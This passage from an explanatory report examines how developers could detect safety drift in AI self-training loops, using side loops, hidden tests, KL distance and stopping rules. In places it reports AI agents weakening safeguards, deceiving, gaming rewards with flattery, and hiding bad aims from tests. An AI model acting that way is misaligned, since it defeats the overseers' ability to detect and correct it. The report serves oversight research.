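| Gradient norm and loss | The failure disturbs training itself | Thousands of steps, which logs already contain | High for broken runs, very low for safety |
| Internal precursors | Someone knows the mechanism | Dozens of repeated runs, some without the event | High for a few well-understood abilities |
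| Distance from a fixed reference model | Harmful changes stand out from harmless ones | Thousands of answers per round | Moderate, as a reason to investigate |
| Small failures on hidden tests | Small failures have the same causes as large ones | Around 10,000 tasks per round | High, unless models recognize the tests |

### Ten rounds are too few for the classic signals

Near some tipping points a system recovers more slowly, so the autocorrelation between consecutive readings, a, rises toward 1. A developer could try to estimate a from a safety score measured once per round. With n readings, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

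√((1 − a²)/n)

which is 0.27 for a = 0.5 and ten rounds. An estimate of 0.5 is then compatible with almost any value from 0 to 1.

The estimate also tends to be too low. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, call the usual estimators severely biased below 50 readings. A common approximation for the bias, often credited to Maurice Kendall, is −(1 + 3a)/n, where a is the true value and n is the number of readings. With ten rounds, a true value of 0.9 is estimated at about 0.53 on average, and a true value of 0.5 at about 0.25. The difference between a loop that barely recovers and one that recovers quickly shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28, which is about one standard error, so the classic signal is lost.

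Correcting the bias doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Sørbye and colleagues simulated 10,000 series for each of many true values and used them to build a better correction. With 15 readings, it removed nearly all of the bias, but the typical error rose from 0.26 to 0.29 because the corrected estimates were more scattered.

How many rounds would be enough? Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, count a rise as detected only if it exceeds the combined uncertainty of the earlier and later estimates. For a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, with n rounds in each period, this means

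0.4 > 1.96 · (√(0.75/n) + √(0.19/n))

so n must be at least 41. The developer would need about 80 rounds in total, with the same procedure throughout and a itself steady within each period. Variance is worse here and needs about 160 rounds per period. Adding more test questions makes each score more exact, but ten rounds still give only ten scores.

Even with plenty of data, these statistics may not work in a feedback system. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) tested several standard alarms on stock-market crises and on a simulated film recommender that learns from its own recommendations. To pass, an alarm had to have a false-alarm rate between 3% and 7%, so that no method could look good by sounding more often. None passed on either data set. In the market data, the autocorrelation alarm that came closest sounded in 5 of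 38 calm periods but only 1 of 16 periods with a crisis. Mullett's own detector never sounded. The market sample is tiny, but the recommender data included 4,755 users without a collapse. These results are a reason to distrust the statistics until someone tests them on real training loops, but they don't prove that the statistics would fail there, because neither system trains a language model.

### What thousands of readings within a round can show

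A single training run can produce 10,000 readings. The standard error at a = 0.5 is then 0.009 and the bias is negligible, so a rise to 0.55 would be obvious. But these readings measure how the weights recover from one training step to the next. The weights can recover from every disturbance within a hundred steps, and the run can still produce a model that rates flattering answers too highly when it judges its successor.

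The same is true of the gradient norm and the loss. They help engineers catch a run that is breaking down, though in K2-Horizon's flagship the norm gave at most ten steps of warning. Monitoring the loss on held-out examples can work somewhat better. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) deliberately destabilized a small image classifier and tracked its loss on examples held out of training. Over 20 random seeds, this detected trouble earlier than alarms based on the ordinary loss, with no false alarms in normal training. However, the artificial fault was severe, and a gradual loss of safety might not affect such a monitor.

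### Disturbing a copy on purpose

A developer can disturb a copy of the model and see whether it recovers, instead of waiting for a chance disturbance. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, briefly raised the step size while three reinforcement learning methods were training a simulated robot to run. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 kept learning. All three had earned similar scores before the disturbance, so those scores would not have revealed the difference.

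The disturbance has to resemble something that could happen. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures a model's safety margin by changing its weights in random directions and recording how often harmful requests succeed. This gives an average over random directions, but training changes the weights in particular ones, so a model could have a wide average margin and almost none in the direction of the next round's update.

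Recovery tests can also warn too late. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, repeatedly trained a small language model on its own stories, then tried to repair copies from different generations with a small amount of real text. After this repair, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 64 for the copy from generation 2, 57 for generation 4, 92 for generation 6 and 124 for generation 8. Repair first became clearly harder at generation 6, which was also the median generation at which collapse became visible across five runs. The repair test used only one of those runs. A larger amount of real text brought all four copies to between 37 and 41, so the later models could still be repaired.

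### Measuring the gain in side loops

A developer can measure the loop gain directly with side loops, which are short copies of the training loop that start from the same model and run beside it. Nobody uses the models they produce. Half of the side loops start with a small planted fault, and the other half serve as controls. The gain is the difference between the two groups after one round, divided by the difference at the start.

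Suppose the planted fault makes a model comply with 10 percentage points more harmful requests than an untouched copy, and that otherwise identical runs typically differ by 1.5 points. With eight planted loops and eight controls, the standard error of the difference is

1.5 · √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.75 points

which is 0.075 in terms of the gain. If the measured gain is 0.8, the 95% range is about 0.64 to 0.96, so the fault is probably shrinking. With only two loops in each group, the range would be 0.15 to 1.45, and the developer couldn't tell whether the fault was shrinking or growing. Running the loops for three rounds also helps, because a gain of 0.8 leaves about half of the planted fault while a gain of 1.2 increases it by about 70%.

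This is the most useful of the eight statistics because it doesn't require a long history, but it does require repeated runs, since chance differences between runs can look like an effect of the loop. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights trained on problems it had generated, and its accuracy on a fresh exam rose from 8.7% to 13.8% and then 16.7% over three generations. Retraining on the third generation's data with another random seed gave 16.9%, so the overall result was reproducible. But one replicate and its original disagreed on 144 questions; one was right on 87 of them and the other on 57. Someone who had only those two models might have concluded that one was better trained.

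A side loop must also copy everything that the main loop passes on. *The Frontier Must Grow* points out that starting each generation from the original weights doesn't make the process less recursive if the data carry over. *Break Step* (2026) found that if a model's text generator reuses the same random draws in every generation, the phrases those draws favor become more common each time. Using a separate seed for each request prevents this. A side loop whose seed setting differs from the main loop's could therefore have a quite different gain.

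The gain may also depend on the size of the fault, as it did in the chemical reactor, so the developer should repeat the measurement with a larger fault. The main weakness of side loops is that they measure only planted faults. A model that hides a bad aim during tests could pass it on without changing any measured trait.

### Why acceleration comes too late

Reactor alarms look for a temperature curve that bends upward. A developer could do the same with the rate of safety failures by computing the second difference, y_n − 2y_(n−1) + y_(n−2). If a deviation grows by a factor g per round and now stands at d, its second difference is

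d · (1 − 1/g)²

When g = 1.2, the second difference is only d/36. Random errors in the three readings combine, so its noise is √6, or about 2.4, times the noise in a single reading. For the second difference to be twice its noise, d must be about 176 times the noise in a single reading. If the developer knows the normal failure rate, the deviation d would have been obvious long before then.

Acceleration is also a late warning sign in sudden transitions. Mullett applied a second difference to published results on model collapse and found that it was 22.6 times as large at generation 2 as in later generations. But perplexity had already jumped at generation 1, and the second difference was large because that jump had just ended.

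### Internal signs of a coming change

Howe's precursor for induction is good evidence that, when researchers understand an ability, looking inside the model can give much earlier warning than the loss does. But establishing the precursor took dozens of repeated runs.

The evidence for more general internal signs is weaker. Zhang measured entropy on a fixed set of texts. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In all five runs on stories, entropy halved before perplexity reached five times its best value, with a median lead of two generations.

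Zhang's results for GPT-2, a larger model, show how much this depends on definitions. Entropy fell below half at generation 4, three generations before perplexity passed the same limit. But by generation 4, perplexity had more than doubled from its best value of 23 to 50, which any developer would notice. In another GPT-2 run, where the training data included 10% real text, the rule from the first experiment gave a false alarm. Entropy fell below half by generation 2, but perplexity never exceeded 34 and both measures later improved.

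An internal alarm can also detect nearly every failure but often come too late to predict it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to flag answers that are about to get stuck repeating themselves. On two models, the alarm usually came before the repetition began. On a third, Mistral, the classifiers detected 99% of failures, but the median first alarm came after the repetition had started. A developer who saw only the detection rate would miss this difference in timing.

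### Distance from a fixed model

Comparing each new model with a fixed reference, rather than with the previous model, keeps many small changes from adding up unnoticed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Its value depends on which of the two models writes those answers.

Suppose the new model gives a certain kind of harmful answer 5% of the time, and the reference model gives it one time in a million. Averaged over the reference model's answers, the KL is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, because those answers almost never include the harmful kind. Averaged over the new model's answers, it is

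0.05 · ln 50,000 + 0.95 · ln 0.95 ≈ 0.49

or almost ten times as much. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compared the two versions in simulations that combined a new bad behavior with harmless drift. Over a range of amounts of each, an alarm based on the new model's answers could detect the behavior in 63% of combinations, against 22% for the other version.

Even the better version can miss a serious change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that over-optimization routinely occurs under strict KL limits, because a model can adopt a flattering tone, for example, while hardly changing its overall distance from the reference. The self-distilled models of Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed mostly in the first few words of an answer. If five words out of 500 contain all of the change, averaging over the whole answer makes it look a hundred times smaller, so a developer should measure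 distance separately for the opening words.

The drift index described earlier has a related problem, since it counts harmless changes in layout and wording. A high index is a reason to check what changed, and a low one is only weak evidence of safety.

### Small failures on tests the loop never sees

Counting small failures is cruder than the other methods but measures behavior directly. If a model breaks a minor rule in 0.5% of tasks, a test with 10,000 tasks should produce about 50 violations. If the rate doubles in the next round, the count rises to about 100, and the difference of 50 is about four times its standard error of 12. With only 1,000 tasks, the counts would be about 5 and 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

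The tests used to track safety must not influence any part of the loop. This is harder than keeping them out of the training data, because choosing between models by their test scores also biases the results. Suppose a developer trains five equally safe models, each expected to commit 50 violations on the tests, and keeps the one with the fewest. That model will have about 42 on average, so the loop appears 16% safer although nothing has improved. A developer can avoid this by using one set of tests to choose between models and another to measure progress.

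Small failures must also have something in common with large ones to predict them. The clumsy deceptions in METR's catalogue suggest that today's agents fail in small ways that people can detect. But a model that recognizes the tests, or waits to misbehave until it can succeed, would produce no small failures to count.

### Which parts carry over from reactors and lakes

Formulas about sampling, including the standard errors above and the zero-failure bound, apply to training loops as long as the rounds or tasks being counted are alike. The equation d_(n+1) = g · d_n + b also works for small deviations under a fixed procedure, but the developer has to measure g and b. The critical values of 0.368 for Semenov's vessel and 0.660 for the model lake don't apply, because nothing in a training loop corresponds to them. GPT-2's false alarm suggests that a threshold from one language model may not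 work even for another.

The methods are more useful. Side loops with planted faults serve the same purpose as CSB's tests of T2's recipe, which deliberately created the conditions that worried the investigators. Control loops serve as the unaltered comparison, as Paul Lake did in the Michigan experiments.

The third method is to score alarms as forecasts. Howe lets an alarm sound once per run and gives it credit only if it comes before the event. The scoring requires at least five event-free runs in the data used to set the threshold and at least five more in the data used to test it. Howe reports the lead time with the accuracy of the predicted order, because accuracy alone can mislead.

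### When small pilot loops mislead

Full-size side loops take a lot of compute, so a developer will be tempted to run them with a small model. The K2 team's choice of training data shows the risk. *K2-Horizon* compares three mixtures of text, one rich in web pages, one in mathematics, and one in the example conversations that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. In models with 1.5 billion weights, the conversation-heavy mixture led at every checkpoint the team evaluated and averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for the web-heavy mixture.

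For each mixture, the team trained 33 small models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted trends to their losses. It used those trends to predict benchmark scores for much larger models, rather than simply scaling up the winner. At 31.2 billion weights, the web-heavy mixture had the highest predicted score, 57.4, and the conversation-heavy mixture had the lowest, 55.1. The team chose the web-heavy mixture.

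The reversal was predicted but not measured, because the team followed the prediction and didn't train a large model on the losing mixture. The target was about 20 times the size of the largest model used for the trends and involved about 340 times as much data as any of them had seen. The self-distillation experiments, however, did measure a reversal in safety. The smallest model became slightly safer, so a pilot with that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

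It is better to run pilots at several sizes and look at the trend. If the measured gain is 0.7 at 1 billion weights, 0.8 at 4 billion and 0.9 at 16 billion, every pilot is stable because its gain is below 1, but the same trend would reach 1.0 at 64 billion. The trend might level off before then, so at least one test close to full size is still worth running. Some failures will not show up in any small pilot because the models aren't capable enough to produce them.

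### Changes that reset the record

A clean record is evidence about the procedure that produced it, so the count of clean rounds should restart when the training recipe, the evaluator, or the degree of automation changes. If a loop has ten clean rounds but its recipe changed after the eighth, only two rounds count, and the zero-failure bound rises from 26% to 78%.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it creates a new recipe. In *Break Step*, merely reusing a random seed changed how errors accumulated. Howe's original alarm would have given wrong dates after someone halved the step size. The safest way to find out an edit's effect is to run the side loops again with the new setting.

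A change of evaluator can make a loop look safer than it is. Suppose the old evaluator finds 50 violations in a model's answers and the new one finds 30 in the same answers. If the developer switches evaluators between rounds, recorded violations will fall by 40% even if the model's behavior stays the same. The developer can measure this difference by running both evaluators on the same models for at least one round.

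Changes in automation are easier to miss because they can happen without anyone deciding to make them. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled between March and October 2026. A loop that began in March with frequent human corrections was a different process by October, even if its code was the same. A developer could handle this by keeping the agents' permissions constant for several rounds, then raising them in one step, and having people continue to review a random sample of the work that agents have taken over.

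If something important changes in every round, the count of clean rounds never gets past one, and one clean round can't rule out a failure rate of 95%. Counting is then useless, so confidence has to come from the measured gain and from tests of each model. To make the record informative, a developer has to keep the procedure fixed for a while, which slows the loop's self-improvement.

### Whether the warning comes in time

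An alarm helps only if its lead time is longer than the time people need to notice it, decide what to do and undo the damage. Suppose a round lasts four weeks and an alarm sounds two rounds before a failure, so people have eight weeks to respond. If they need a week to confirm the alarm, a week to decide and two weeks to roll back and repair the system, they finish with four weeks to spare. Two weeks is realistic for rollback and repair, since OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for that long after the July compromise.

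Now suppose that automation shortens a round to one week. The alarm still sounds two rounds ahead, but that is now two weeks, and people still need four weeks. The alarm is as accurate as before but comes too late to be useful. Faster rounds can therefore make a loop more dangerous even if the models are no worse.

One remedy is a hold point, where the next round can't start until people have seen the test results and approved it. The loop then waits while they decide, so one round of warning is enough. But if a one-week review follows each one-week round, the loop runs at half speed, and a company in a close race will want to shorten the reviews.

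Warnings within a training run leave even less time to respond. If each step takes ten seconds, Howe's precursor gives 975 steps, or 2.7 hours, of warning. The loss-based alarm gives 50 steps, or about eight minutes, which is shorter than the half hour between the K2 monitor's checks. Software should therefore be able to stop a run without waiting for a person, but only a person should be able to restart it. The agents that do the research shouldn't be able to change this software, because OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents weakened safeguards.

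Rolling back is harder when the fault began before the alarm, as the K2 engineers found with a checkpoint that looked normal but wasn't. In a training loop, the developer needs to save each round's code, data and tests along with its weights, and return to a round from before the fault began rather than the last round that passed.

### A staged procedure with stopping rules

These findings suggest the following procedure. Most of the evidence for its parts comes from small models, and the procedure as a whole still needs testing.

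1. **Before the loop starts,** list the failures that matter and measure the gain for each in side loops. Set the alarm thresholds, and name the people who can stop the loop. Don't start if the upper end of the range for any gain is 1 or more.
2. **Run the first rounds one at a time,** with a fixed recipe, a fixed evaluator and people reviewing the work. Stop at once after a serious failure. If small failures rise clearly on the hidden tests, hold the next round and repeat the measurement on fresh tests.
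3. **Allow several rounds without a full review** only if the forecast stays within an agreed limit at the upper end of the gain's range. If each round adds 0.2 percentage points of new error, a gain of 0.8 leads to a final deviation of 1 point, but a gain of 0.96 leads to 5 points. If 5 points is unacceptable, the developer needs a better estimate before continuing.
4. **After a change of recipe, evaluator or automation,** go back to the first step for every failure that the change could affect.
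5. **After a confirmed alarm,** return to a saved round from before the fault. Resume only when someone has found the cause and shown in side loops that the repair works.

A developer who watches many statistics will get false alarms, so it is important to repeat a test before acting on an alarm. With eight alarms that each have a 2% false-alarm rate per round, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten rounds is 80%. If each alarm must be confirmed by an independent test with the same error rate, the chance falls to about 3%. However, the second test will miss some real problems. If each test detects 80% of them, both tests will detect only 64%, so a serious failure should stop the loop without confirmation.

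The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues published in April 2025, after a workshop with 20 participants, address mostly different risks. The group recommends that when AI agents automate most of a company's research, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing. By the time agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing and little human help, the group recommends that developers should also promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks and have enough security to keep people or AI systems from stealing their software.

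A company needs both approaches. Side loops and hidden tests would not detect an agent that is secretly training another model on the company's computers, because that model is outside the loop being measured. A company could also follow all four recommendations while a bad trait slowly grew in its official models. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so they don't specify a measurement that should stop a loop. They also say developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them, which is a good argument for having people check the evaluator in every stage above.

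They also wrote that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Preparation that began in April 2025 would therefore finish no earlier than April 2027. The 2026 staff surveys suggest that Anthropic had already passed the first threshold and OpenAI was close to it, so the companies may have reached it before the safeguards could be ready.

Anthropic and OpenAI each carried out parts of the procedure in 2026. Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for automated research and let METR review its risk report, but METR had doubts about whether the models were still below the threshold, which shows how hard it is to apply a threshold that depends on judgment. OpenAI's response to the July compromise resembles the fifth step, although the company was responding to a failure that had already happened. If both companies measured the gain and set a limit on it in advance, they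 would have a reason to stop earlier, while the deviation was still small.
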